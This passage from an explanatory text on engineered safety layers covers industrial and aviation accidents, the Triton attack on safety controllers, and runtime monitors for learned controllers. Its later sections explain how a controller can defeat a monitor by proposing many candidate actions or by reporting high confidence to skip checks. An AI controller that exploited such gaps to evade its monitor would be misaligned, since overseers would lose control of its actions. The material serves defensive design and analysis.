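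More than 250,000 litres escaped. The vapour cloud grew to about 360 metres across and exploded just after 06:01, probably because of a spark from a firewater pump. The fire engulfed more than 20 tanks and burned for five days. The Institution of Chemical Engineers counts 43 people injured and about 2,000 evacuated. Nobody died, probably because it was early on a Sunday.

Technicians tested the switch by raising a lever to simulate a full tank, then returning it to the horizontal position. The lever could also move down, because the same model could detect low fuel levels in other tanks. On Tank 912, the lower position only disabled the switch. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, but the manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had not explained this to the installer, Motherwell Control Systems. The installer's staff apparently thought the padlock was to prevent tampering, and they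 left it off. Without the padlock, the lever could stay in the disabled position after a test or drop into it.

In the formula for probability of failure on demand (PFD), each test resets the chance of a hidden failure to zero. At Buncefield, technicians could leave the switch disabled after a test, so more frequent testing would have created more opportunities for this failure.

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August, about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again. At other times they called Motherwell, which never established why it kept sticking. Nobody entered the 14 failures in the defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck.

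The two devices used different sensors and failed in different ways, so someone analysing only the hardware could easily have treated them as independent. But both depended on the same company, Motherwell, which had installed the switch and maintained the gauge, and on the same site managers, who had not properly assessed Motherwell's competence for either job. The managers had also let unreliable protection become normal. In 2004 they kept Tank 912 in use for about three months after learning that its previous switch did not work, and a neighbouring tank ran for at least nine months without one. The emergency stop button on the control screens had never been connected, and some supervisors did not know this.

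The Competent Authority found that the weakness of each device had made the site more dependent on the other. Managers never looked at the two problems together. Independent auditors had visited the site, but they checked whether it had a safety management system, not whether anyone followed it.

The first recommendation in the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007) was to systematically assess the safety integrity level that each site needs. Such an assessment sets a target for a high-level switch, but someone still has to check whether the switch's padlock is missing. TAV later added a pin that stops the switch's lever from moving below the horizontal, which made a missing padlock matter less.

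## What happens when the safety layer itself is wrong, silent or attacked?

The high-level switch at Buncefield did nothing while the tank overflowed. A safety layer can also fail by intervening when nothing is wrong, or an attacker can take control of it. Official reports on an airliner, a metro and a petrochemical plant describe how each kind of failure happened.

### Two false dives on Qantas flight 72

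On 7 October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its nose dropped. The command to dive lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. A milder dive followed less than three minutes later. The pilots had commanded neither dive, and there was no turbulence. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), traces both dives to functions that keep the aircraft from pitching up too far.

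The A330's stall protection depends on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If it gets too large, the wings stall and lose lift. The flight computers therefore push the nose down when the angle is too high, and the pilots cannot override them while they do so. The pilots are the controller here and the stall protection is a safety layer, although it runs on the same computers as ordinary flight control.

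Three sensors measure the angle, one on the left of the fuselage and two close together on the right. Each has its own data unit, which passes the reading to the flight computers along with airspeed and other measurements. On this flight, the unit for the left sensor began sending brief, wildly wrong values. It probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another, but investigators never found what triggered the fault. The other two units worked normally.

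One faulty unit out of three should not have mattered. For most measurements, the computers used the middle of the three values, so a single wild reading had little effect. They treated the angle of attack differently because both right-hand sensors can be wrong in the same way when the aircraft slips sideways, and would then outvote the correct one on the left. The computers instead averaged the left sensor and one of the right-hand sensors, with extra rules to keep out bad readings:

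1. They compared all three readings 25 times a second. If one stayed too far from the middle value for more than a second, they ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
2. As soon as one of the two averaged readings jumped away from the middle value, they held the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
3. When the 1.2 seconds ended, they accepted the average of the current readings once without comparing them, then returned to normal.

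The computers therefore accepted a wrong reading if it was present when the 1.2-second hold ended. On flight 72, one short spike started the hold and another was present when it ended. The left sensor read 50.6 degrees and the right read 2.3, so the computers used the average, about 26 degrees. The stall protection moved the elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the aircraft, by 4 degrees. A second function, which counters a tendency of the nose to rise at high speed, added 6 degrees. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' sidesticks had no effect on pitch.

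Airbus had introduced this flaw while fixing another one. The original rules came from the smaller A320 and had no 1.2-second hold. During a test flight of the closely related A340 in December 1991, both right-hand sensors were temporarily wrong and the computers rejected the correct left one. Airbus then rewrote the rules. In its safety assessment, Airbus considered a false dive that the crew could not counteract, but identified only one possible cause, two data units failing together. It did not consider that one unit could produce two spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

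The duplicated computers did not help. Each had two channels that checked each other, and different teams wrote the software for each channel, but both teams worked from the same specification. The channels sampled the data at slightly different moments, so they disagreed briefly during the first dive, and the first computer handed control of the elevators to another. That computer followed the same rules and commanded the second dive.

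Airbus later redesigned the algorithm so that wrong data from any one unit cannot affect it, according to the ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*. The false dives on flight 72 were the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours, which the ATSB considered within the regulators' limit for an event of this severity. Airbus had aimed for fewer than one case per billion hours. At that rate, the chance of even one case in 28 million hours would have been below 3%, so Airbus's estimate was probably far too optimistic.

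### A train that the track did not detect

The Washington Metro's control system, which dates from the early 1970s, separates automatic driving from automatic protection. *Automatic train operation* starts the train, holds its speed and stops it at the platform. *Automatic train protection* sets a maximum speed for each stretch of track to keep trains apart. A third part handles routes and timetables. The train runs at the lowest speed that any of the three parts allows. Staff in the control centre cannot raise the protection system's limit, which normally applies even when an operator drives by hand. A mistake in the driving software or the timetable should therefore not cause a collision.

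The protection system must locate the trains to set safe speeds. The track is divided into about 3,000 electrical sections called track circuits. A transmitter at one end of each section sends a signal through the rails to a receiver at the other. If the signal arrives, the system treats the section as empty. A train's wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal, so the system treats the section as occupied. The signal also stops if the transmitter fails, so the system then holds trains back even when the section is empty.

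On 22 June 2009, a train stopped near Fort Totten station in Washington, and the automatic train control system did not detect it. Another train, running automatically, hit it from behind. Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train, and ambulances took 52 to hospital. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) explains that the track section's transmitter produced a stray signal that leaked to the receiver through the metal equipment rack. The stray signal was so similar to the real one that the system treated the section as empty even when a train was keeping the real signal from reaching the receiver.

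Five days earlier, a crew had replaced a part on the track and raised the transmitter's power from 30% to 55%. The new setting was within the design limits, but it made the stray signal strong enough to cause a false reading at the receiver. From then on, almost every train went undetected in that section.

Nobody noticed the fault, because trains kept getting through. The system sends speed commands only to sections it considers occupied, so each train lost its command in the faulty section. A train without a command has to stop, so each one slowed down, but its momentum carried it into the next section, where the commands returned. Operators were used to brief losses like this in heavy traffic.

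The train that stopped on 22 June was following another one closely. Its operator was driving by hand at about 25 miles per hour, although the system allowed 45, and when the commands disappeared the train stopped with its whole length inside the faulty section. The rule that a train stops when it loses its commands was meant to be safe, but it left this train where the system could not detect it. The next train had also stopped, but after 39 seconds it received a command to go at 55 miles per hour. Because the track curved, its operator saw the train ahead too late to avoid a collision, though she applied the emergency brake before the impact.

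Separating driving from protection did not help here, because the driving software relied on the protection system to keep trains apart. The control centre's screens used the same track data. The protection system also calculated speeds only from the current state of each section and kept no record of earlier states. That kept the calculation simple, but it meant the system could not detect that a train had entered the section and never come out.

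The control centre received alarms about the section, but faulty track circuits were producing about 8,000 alarms a week across the network, most of them from about 100 sections. The transit authority had classified these alarms as minor, and its computer deleted each one after a minute if nobody responded. The NTSB concluded that the controllers could not have been expected to notice the danger.

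### Malware in the safety controllers

In 2017 attackers took over safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. SecurityWeek reported a security firm's early assessment that the plant was probably in Saudi Arabia. The controllers belonged to the plant's safety instrumented system, which shuts the plant down in an emergency. The attackers' malware, Triton, could disable the controllers or make them work unsafely. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the attack to a Russian government research institute.

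The attackers moved through the plant's office and industrial networks until they reached the safety system. The Triton malware then gave them complete remote control of it. But the malware contained bugs, and in August several safety controllers detected that something was wrong and shut the plant down. Investigators looking for the cause found the malware. The attackers later got back into one of the plant's file servers to learn how the plant had responded.

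The controllers' design prevented a possible disaster by reacting to the attackers' programming mistakes. Malware without those mistakes might have stayed hidden until the plant needed its safety system.

Disabling a safety system does not in itself cause an accident. According to a US government analysis quoted by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, these systems do not control the process directly, so a plant that is running correctly continues to do so. The danger comes if something else goes wrong, or if the attackers also interfere with the process. Attackers who can reach several of a plant's layers can disable them together, even if the layers' ordinary failures are independent.

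The plant had separate safety controllers, but attackers could reach and alter them through the network connections. The FBI recommends that plants keep safety systems on isolated networks and use one-way gateways to send data out. Computers that engineers use to configure the controllers should never connect to any other network. The controllers belong in locked cabinets, and operators should get an alarm whenever a controller's physical key switch is in the "program" position. The advice also applies to other manufacturers' controllers, since attackers could design similar malware for them.

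### Comparing sensors and limiting authority

A layer that relies on one sensor will act on that sensor's readings even when they are wrong. Comparing several sensors can prevent this, but it adds equipment and requires a rule for resolving disagreements. As the A340 test flight showed, two wrong sensors can outvote a correct one. With only two sensors, the layer can detect a disagreement but cannot tell which reading is right. It then has to enter a safe state or, if there is none, switch itself off and leave the controller without protection.

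How strongly the safety layer can act determines how much harm a wrong intervention can do. On the A330, the two functions could together move the elevators by 10 degrees in cruise, enough to injure more than 100 people. The limits were stricter near the ground, where a false dive would be most dangerous. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acted only if the measured angle of attack stayed too high for two seconds. The computers rejected any unit that was wrong for more than one second, so the spikes could not trigger a dive there. The other function worked only at high speed with the landing gear and flaps retracted.

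Airbus also simulated a false dive just above 500 feet, at approach speed. The aircraft lost less than 100 feet even if the pilots did nothing. The ATSB considered it very unlikely that the flaw could have caused anything worse than the injuries on flight 72. But the stricter limits also delay the protection by two seconds in a real stall below 500 feet, where the aircraft has the least height in which to recover.

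The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX automatically pushed the nose down at high angles of attack by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the large horizontal surface of the tail. It relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time and could act repeatedly. False readings triggered it before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

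Boeing said it designed MCAS to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s, not to protect it from stalls. By that description, MCAS was part of the aircraft's normal control rather than a safety layer. It still needed the same safeguards as a safety layer, because a wrong sensor reading could make it act against the pilots. Boeing's revised version compares readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and acts only once each time the angle becomes too high. The pilots can always counteract it by pulling back on the control column.

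### Testing the layer

A silent fault stays hidden until someone tests the layer or an accident happens. The Washington Metro had an earlier warning in 2005, when a section of track near Rosslyn station twice failed to detect a stopped train in one evening. Both times, the operator of the following train saw the danger and braked, stopping about 50 feet short in one case and 20 feet short in the other.

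Engineers replaced the equipment but never established the cause. Tests in 2009 found the same kind of stray signal in the old parts, and records showed that the section had intermittently failed to detect trains since at least 1988.

The engineers learned that a section could detect a train at either end but miss one in the middle. Technicians test a section by laying a metal connection across the rails to imitate an axle, and the routine test did this at only one position, near the transmitter. After Rosslyn, the authority told technicians to test the middle as well. None of the technicians the NTSB interviewed four years later knew about the instruction.

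After the new part was installed near Fort Totten, a maintenance crew did the routine test near the transmitter, and the section passed. When investigators tested the middle of the section after the collision, the system did not detect the test connection. The leader of the installation crew said she had tested three positions, but the recorded data could not confirm this.

The engineers had also written a program that searched old track data for trains that had disappeared, and recommended running it once a month. A monthly check would have had only about a one-in-six chance of falling in the five days between the repair and the collision. After the collision, the authority ran the program twice a day. For faults that maintenance introduces, a thorough test right after the work is more useful than frequent routine tests.

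Thorough testing takes equipment out of service. When the Fort Totten crew finished, just before the first morning train, the section was still switching erratically between "occupied" and "empty". They reported this, and someone opened a work order, but nobody acted on it. Their supervisor later told investigators that technicians should shut down a faulty section and deal with the consequences later, but that "the mentality now is move trains". Testing can also do damage, as with the switch at Buncefield.

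### Safe states and locked controllers

A layer designed to fail into a safe state will do so reliably only for the failures its designers anticipated. The Metro's track circuits handled a missing signal safely but had no defence against a false one. A 1980 study of how Metro trains could collide had not considered failures in the train control system. The NTSB recommended a full analysis of such failures and an additional check that used track data to detect disappearing trains in real time. That check would be useful only if it produced far fewer false alarms than the existing checks.

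Safe states also have drawbacks. At the petrochemical plant, the drawback was an unplanned shutdown. During flight 72's second dive, the A330's computers no longer treated one another as reliable and switched to a simpler mode without stall protection or automatic trim. The switch helped make the dive milder, but it also left the pilots without those functions while they were dealing with numerous warnings, most of them false.

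Restricting who can reprogram a safety layer makes it harder to attack but also harder to correct. The A330 needed new software to remove the flaw in its rules. Schneider Electric, which made the controllers that Triton attacked, released a corrected version in June 2018, but the FBI warned in 2022 that vulnerable older versions were still in use. If a plant allows changes only with a physical key, someone has to visit the controller for every change. That is acceptable for a layer that rarely changes, but a serious drawback if its limits need frequent revision.

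### Can a safety layer add more risk than it removes?

A safety layer reduces harm overall if the accidents it prevents outweigh the harm from its wrong interventions:

d(1 − p)H > sh

Here *d* is how often a danger arises that the controller will not handle, *p* is the probability that the layer fails when needed, and *H* is the harm from each accident. *s* is how often the layer intervenes wrongly, and *h* is the harm from each wrong intervention.

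If the A330's protections prevent one crash that would kill 300 people in every 100 million flight hours, they save three lives per million hours. One event like flight 72, with 12 serious injuries, in 28 million hours adds about 0.4 serious injuries per million hours. The protections are clearly worth having, even if they prevent a crash that rarely.

If each false dive instead killed all 300 people, the protections would take almost 11 lives per million hours and save three, so the same layer with the same fault would do more harm than good. Limiting a layer's authority can therefore matter as much as making it more reliable.

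The number of crashes prevented in this example is invented, and the rate of false dives is based on a single event. Airbus told the ATSB that its newer, more automated aircraft have lower accident rates than earlier generations. Such protections may be part of the reason, but the newer aircraft also differ in many other ways.

The formula also leaves out how people change their behaviour once they have a safety layer. A layer that has silently failed does harm because people rely on it. In Washington, trains could take blind curves at 55 miles per hour because the protection system was supposed to keep them apart. A layer that allows a machine to run closer to danger therefore has to be more reliable than one that only backs up a cautious controller.

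Removing the safety layer is not always safer, as the disabled braking system in Tempe showed. Engineers can sometimes use a cruder rule while they repair the layer. After the near-collisions at Rosslyn, the Metro let only one train at a time into the affected stretch, and staff had to confirm that it had left before the next could enter. This was slower but did not depend on the faulty track circuit.

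The risk of attack comes mostly from the safety layer's connections to other systems. A high-level shutdown, which keeps a tank from overfilling, can read its sensor and close its valve without any link to the office network. Engineers add such links to collect data or simplify maintenance, and can remove many of them without weakening the protection.

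## Can a safety layer make a learned controller safe?

In the accidents described so far, people or hand-written programs controlled the machine. Engineers increasingly want to use *learned controllers*, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training. The proofs behind safety kernels and Simplex assume nothing about the controller, so in principle it can be a neural network.

### Why learned controllers revived the idea

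Engineers cannot easily verify a learned controller, partly because they have no exact specification to verify it against. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues point out in *Certified Control* (2021) that developers use machine learning to interpret camera images because nobody can write down an exact rule for the task. Road testing is a poor substitute for verification. A company would need about 275 million miles of driving to show with 95% confidence that its cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do, and any change to the code would invalidate the result.

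Developers also retrain learned controllers often, which makes a separate safety layer more attractive because its safety argument does not change with the network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda by 14 specialists, recommends this approach for vehicles and drones that use large AI models. The model would run under a Simplex layer with a verified fallback instead of serving as the trusted core of the system.

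### Shielding

In *reinforcement learning*, a controller tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. A robot that trains this way in the real world may damage itself or hurt someone before it has learned anything useful, so a safety layer has to work during training as well as afterwards.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues proposed a layer called a *shield* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). Engineers compute the shield before training, from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. The computation treats safety as a game in which the environment makes the worst possible moves.

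Suppose a robot moves along a row of squares towards a cliff. At each step it can raise its speed by one, keep it or lower it by one, up to a maximum of three, and it then moves that many squares. The computation works backwards from the accident:

1. Mark every state in which the robot has gone over the edge.
2. Mark every state from which all possible actions lead to a marked state. If the robot is on the last square at a speed of two, even slowing to one takes it over the edge.
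3. Repeat until there is nothing new to mark. The second pass marks a speed of three with two squares left, because slowing to two puts the robot on the last square at a speed of two.

The unmarked states form the recoverable set. If the robot has four squares left and a speed of two, speeding up would lead to a marked state, so the shield only lets it keep its speed or slow down.

Engineers can put the shield before or after the learned controller. A shield placed before the controller gives it a list of safe actions at each step, and the controller picks one. A shield placed after the controller replaces any unsafe choice with a safe one. In both positions, the shield forbids only actions that could lead to an unavoidable accident, a property Alshiekh and colleagues call "minimum interference".

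As with Simplex, the guarantee holds only if the model covers everything the real environment can do. But the model can leave out anything that doesn't affect the safety rule, so it may be much simpler than the controller's task.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that generates the model automatically and computes the shield once before training. Its demonstrations use small grid worlds, one with a slippery floor beside lava and another with an opponent that tries to catch the robot. On the slippery floor, the shield can use a threshold for the acceptable probability of ending up in the lava. The tool can generate the model because the simulation software already contains the world's rules. For a real machine, engineers still have to build the model and show that it is cautious enough.

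### Neural Simplex

A shield corrects the controller's mistakes but doesn't necessarily stop it from making them again. In the original Simplex, the advanced controller stayed disconnected after a dangerous command until a person re-enabled it. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, use the time during which the fallback is in control to retrain the network:

1. The network proposes a command that would take the machine out of the recoverable set, and the fallback takes over.
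2. The network keeps proposing commands, but they no longer reach the machine.
3. For each proposal, a simulation works out what would have happened one step later. A training program gives the network a large penalty if the result would have been unrecoverable, and otherwise a reward for good performance.
4. The network regains control when the machine is far enough from the edge of the recoverable set. In another version, the system simulates the retrained network for several steps and returns control if it would not trigger the fallback again.

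Phan and colleagues tested this on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which provided about 71,000 retraining steps. They then tested the network on its own from 1,000 starting positions. Before retraining, it made an unrecoverable move in 100 runs and reached the target in 865. After retraining, it made an unrecoverable move in 8 runs and reached the target in 970. Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less, probably because retraining concentrated on situations where the network had gone wrong.

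They also simulated an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. The pump cannot take back an excessive dose, so the fallback can only switch it off, and has to do so early. The researchers deliberately undertrained the network, and the fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none after that.

The penalty was essential in a test with a simulated pendulum. Each network trained only on the safe commands that replaced dangerous ones ended all 1,000 of its test runs with an unrecoverable command. Networks penalized for their own dangerous proposals issued no unrecoverable commands.

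Later work extended the approach. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) applied it to a simulated microgrid (a small local electricity grid), which stayed within its limits even when an attacker manipulated the neural network's inputs. In the Black-Box Simplex design, even the fallback can be a neural network, because the decision module checks each plan. Mehmood and colleagues used neural networks to steer groups of simulated F-16s. The aircraft never collided, even though the networks occasionally produced unsafe commands.

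### Do learned controllers come to depend on the layer?

A controller that trains with a safety layer may never experience the consequences of its mistakes. Researchers at Vanderbilt University, the US Air Force Research Laboratory and a research company tested whether this makes the controller unsafe once the layer is removed (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022, *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*). They trained 880 controllers to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, using several kinds of safety layer and two training algorithms. They tested each controller 100 times with the layer on and again with it off.

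The docking layer enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft approached its target. One group of controllers trained with a layer that simulated its fallback. These controllers docked successfully in 92% of tests with the layer on but 34% with it off. Other groups showed no such drop, and results within a group varied with the random numbers used in training. Hamilton and colleagues concluded that controllers sometimes come to depend on the layer they train with, and that the risk of this is always present.

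Success rates can also hide the problem. The results below are for docking in two dimensions with a layer that used a precomputed safe set:

| Training | Docked, layer on | Docked, layer off | Steps per run over a limit, layer off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No layer, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 132 |
| No layer, penalty for breaking a limit | 67% | 68% | 1.1 |
| Layer, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Layer, penalty for each intervention | 88% | 89% | 1.2 |

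Controllers trained with the safety layer but without a penalty docked almost as often after the layer was removed. But they broke the speed limits about 155 times per run, slightly more than controllers trained without a layer. The layer had kept them within the limits during training, but they hadn't learned to stay there on their own. Controllers trained with a penalty did learn this, whether or not they also trained with a layer.

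Penalizing interventions did not always prevent dependence on the safety layer. In the group whose success had fallen from 92% to 34%, success still fell from 73% to 46% with the penalty. Hamilton and colleagues found that the most consistent method was to train without a layer and penalize violations. This is possible in a simulator, where a crash does no harm. When training itself has to be safe, they recommend a layer with a penalty.

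A newer experiment suggests that the layer can also improve what the controller learns. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), controllers choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. Controllers trained without the safety layer and its penalty needed more frequent commands. For a pendulum, the average interval fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds. The experiment removed the layer and penalty together, so it cannot separate their effects.

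A controller that relies on its safety layer in every run needs a more reliable layer than one that rarely relies on it, so dependence matters even if nobody plans to remove the layer.

### Learned pilots in an F-16

The best-known test of learned controllers under an older safety system used the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California. In late 2022, the Air Force and the military research agency DARPA installed learned controllers that could fly it. According to the aviation news outlet The Air Current, the aircraft received new computers for the purpose but kept its "safety trips", a system proven in the late 1990s. The trips monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, they disconnect the experimental controller, stabilize the aircraft and hand control to a human safety pilot.

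Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that a trip can be disconcerting because "things still look like they're going bad initially". He considered it hugely important that the team left the trips unchanged while letting "completely unproven robots" fly the aircraft. The team classed every test flight as low risk, meaning no more dangerous than an ordinary F-16 flight.

The programme made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, as Kohler reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024). The team began with defensive manoeuvres and went on to mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots had a switch to disconnect the AI but never had to use it during the dogfights.

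The programme showed that a team can change a learned controller quickly and still fly it in a real aircraft at an acceptable risk. But 21 flights were too few to show how safe the controllers were. Even if they caused an emergency on one flight in ten, there would be an 11% chance of 21 flights without one. The tests were also tightly constrained, with a trained pilot in the cockpit as the final fallback, so they didn't show how well the automatic trips would protect an aircraft with nobody on board. Kohler's account covers the pilots' switch but not the number of automatic trips, which would be better evidence of how often the controllers came close to a limit.

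### When the controller can try again

Simplex checks one command at a time, but many learned controllers generate several candidate actions or propose another after each rejection. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that multiple proposals can defeat a monitor that looks reliable.

Suppose the monitor uses a statistical test that wrongly admits 5% of bad actions. If the controller proposes *n* bad actions and the errors are independent, the probability that the monitor admits at least one is

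1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

This is 0.40 for 10 attempts and 0.92 for 50, even if nobody designed the controller to get around the monitor.

The risk of admitting a bad candidate depends on how the monitor's errors are related. If the monitor misjudges either all the bad candidates or none, more attempts don't raise the risk. If it never misjudges more than one, 20 attempts make a wrong admission certain. Engineers usually don't know which case applies, so they can't treat the monitor's 5% error rate as a limit on the risk from the controller.

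To fix this, the monitor can compute the whole set of permitted actions from its own information, and engineers can limit the probability that this set contains any bad action. If it contains none, the controller can't get a bad action approved, however many actions it proposes. Wan and colleagues prove that a guarantee for every possible controller requires limiting that probability. The worst controller would pick a bad action whenever the set contained one, so its chance of carrying out a bad action equals the chance that the set contains one.

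The controller must also have no route to the actuators except through the monitor, an old requirement called complete mediation. Some other routes are easy to overlook. For example, if the monitor skips its check whenever the controller reports high confidence, the controller can bypass it by always reporting high confidence. But the controller can safely suggest which permitted actions to consider, because this can only shrink the set of permitted actions.

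Under these conditions, the probability of breaking a limit during a whole run is at most

Γ + Σε + η

Γ is the probability that the monitor's estimate of the machine's state is wrong at any point. Σε is the sum over all steps of the probability that the monitor computes the permitted set incorrectly. η is the remaining risk from the design, including the fallback. The controller does not appear in the formula, so developers can retrain or replace it, even during a run, without changing the bound, although a worse controller triggers the fallback more often.

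Wan and colleagues recommend a fixed calculation for the permitted set, which makes Σε zero. The monitor permits only actions that are safe in every state its sensors cannot rule out. In the earlier braking example, a vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second could safely hold its speed until the next check if it was 36 metres from the wall, but not if it was 34. If the sensor shows only that the distance is between 34 and 36 metres, the vehicle has to brake.

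Shields and barrier functions already define a set of permitted actions, so retrying does not weaken them as long as the monitor has the machine's correct state. The theorem assumes a sound fallback and a correct definition of "safe", and it covers only a single gate in front of the actuators.

### When the monitor cannot tell two states apart

Better calculation cannot make up for missing information. Suppose an action is safe in one state and dangerous in another, and the monitor's readings look similar in both. Wan and colleagues prove that

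α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the highest acceptable probability that the monitor permits a bad action in the dangerous state. β is the highest acceptable probability that it withholds the useful action in the safe state. δ measures how different the readings are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if the monitor can always tell the states apart.

The proof starts from the dangerous state, where the monitor permits the action with probability at most α. Its readings in the safe state differ by at most δ, so it permits the action there with probability at most α + δ. To be useful, it must permit the action there with probability at least 1 − β, so 1 − β cannot be greater than α + δ.

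If δ is 0.2 and engineers accept a 1% risk in the dangerous state, the monitor may have to withhold the action at least 79% of the times when it is safe. Unless they improve the sensing, engineers can avoid this only by choosing an action that is safe in both states, designing the system so that the dangerous state cannot occur, or using the fallback.

### Does the checker have to see as well as the driver?

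Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, calls the learned controller the "doer" and the safety layer the "checker". The checker is supposed to be the simple part, but improving its sensing so that it can recognize pedestrians may require a neural network as complicated as the doer's.

Jackson and colleagues set out this objection in full. Simplex assumes that the controller is the hardest part to get right, but in a self-driving car, interpreting the sensor data is harder than steering and braking. If the monitor relies on the main system's interpretation, it fails when that interpretation is wrong. A monitor that interprets the data itself should be simple enough to verify, avoid needless braking, and prevent collisions in a wide range of conditions. Jackson and colleagues argue that a conventional monitor can meet only two of these three requirements.

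For example, a car's LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, also picks up reflections from snowflakes. A simple monitor might brake whenever at least 10% of the reflections come from something close. It would miss a motorcycle that fills less than 10% of the view, but a much lower threshold would make the car brake for snow. Software that distinguishes snowflakes from obstacles would help, but it would make the monitor harder to verify.

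Their solution is to make the main system supply evidence for each action. To show that the road ahead is clear, the main system selects LiDAR readings that passed between the snowflakes and reached a distant surface. The LiDAR unit digitally signs each reading, so the main system cannot invent or alter one. The monitor checks the signatures and whether the readings cover the path densely enough to rule out an obstacle above a certain size. Finding the right readings may take sophisticated software, but checking them does not. The method still relies on working sensors and works best for questions of geometry. The researchers formally verified the LiDAR check but had not verified a similar check of lane markings in camera images.

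Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) take a different approach in *Synergistic Simplex*. Their group, which includes Lui Sha, had already built a LiDAR monitor that only has to detect obstacles, not identify them. A formula gives the minimum obstacle height that the monitor is guaranteed to detect at each distance, and the engineers use this to calculate a maximum safe speed. But the monitor could not determine whether an obstacle was in the car's lane, so it also stopped the car for harmless objects nearby.

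The new design lets the monitor use lane markings detected by the learned system. Safety standards normally forbid such a link, so the researchers defined when it is acceptable. The monitor must not use anything that feeds into the learned obstacle detector, because one fault could then cause errors in both. It may use lane detection if lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other's output. The researchers argue that a car with faulty lane detection would be unsafe anyway, so the link does not weaken the older monitor's guarantees.

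They tested the idea in a simulator by making the learned driver miss a stationary obstacle:

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle beside the lane: runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Older monitor | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Monitor with lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

No system hit the obstacle beside the lane. With an obstacle in the lane, both monitors stopped the car safely, which ended the run. In a separate simulator, the monitor sent the obstacle's location to the route planner so that it could look for another path before the car braked. The car completed 29 of 39 runs.

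These results show that a monitor can use some learned information and intervene less often. The objection still applies to ordinary traffic, because the guarantee assumes stationary obstacles, working sensors and correct lane detection. One learned model also detected both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and LiDAR data, so glare or an unusual road could affect both kinds of detection at once. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their design is riskier than the older monitor when both fail, although it is no worse than having no monitor.

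A monitor also protects only against the dangers its limits cover. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty high-level commands, such as skipping a required checkpoint or entering a restricted area. A Simplex layer that checked for collisions detected none of these faults in 108 runs, and the car completed its mission 44% of the time, the same as without the layer. A monitor that also checked the mission's rules raised this to 73%, but it still missed many faults, and someone had to write the rules first.

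### What the standards say

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) notes that engineers find it difficult to explain why functions based on machine learning behave as they do, or to guarantee their performance. According to the report, the prospects are better where a known scientific relationship links the inputs to the outputs, because engineers can then show that the model is compatible with safety requirements.

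The ISO/IEC document covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and the use of AI to develop safety functions. It therefore does not rule out learned components in a safety function, but treats a conventional layer around a learned controller as a separate option. One part covers a "supervision function with constraints" that keeps a system within safe limits, and another covers ways to detect when to switch to a different controller.

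TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements. A three-part successor, TS 22440, will cover the same scope and add requirements and examples. According to ISO/IEC, the part with examples was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

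## What is the lowest control layer for an AI agent that acts through software?

The lowest control layer for an AI agent that acts through software depends on the action, whereas for powered rollers it is the motor drive, the last component a command reaches before the rollers turn. When an agent deletes a file on a laptop, the last component that can block the deletion is the laptop's operating system. When it deletes a company's customer database, that component is usually the hosting provider's storage service. The lowest layer often belongs to a company that had no part in building or running the agent.

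### One deletion, eight levels

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair the test copy of a website, and the agent decides to delete a *volume*, a virtual disk at the hosting provider. The model only produces text. The *harness*, the ordinary software around the model, turns that text into a *tool call*, a structured request to run a command, edit a file or use an outside service. A common tool is the *shell*, which runs any command the model writes. The operating system then starts the command, perhaps inside a *sandbox* that restricts which files, processes and networks the command can reach.

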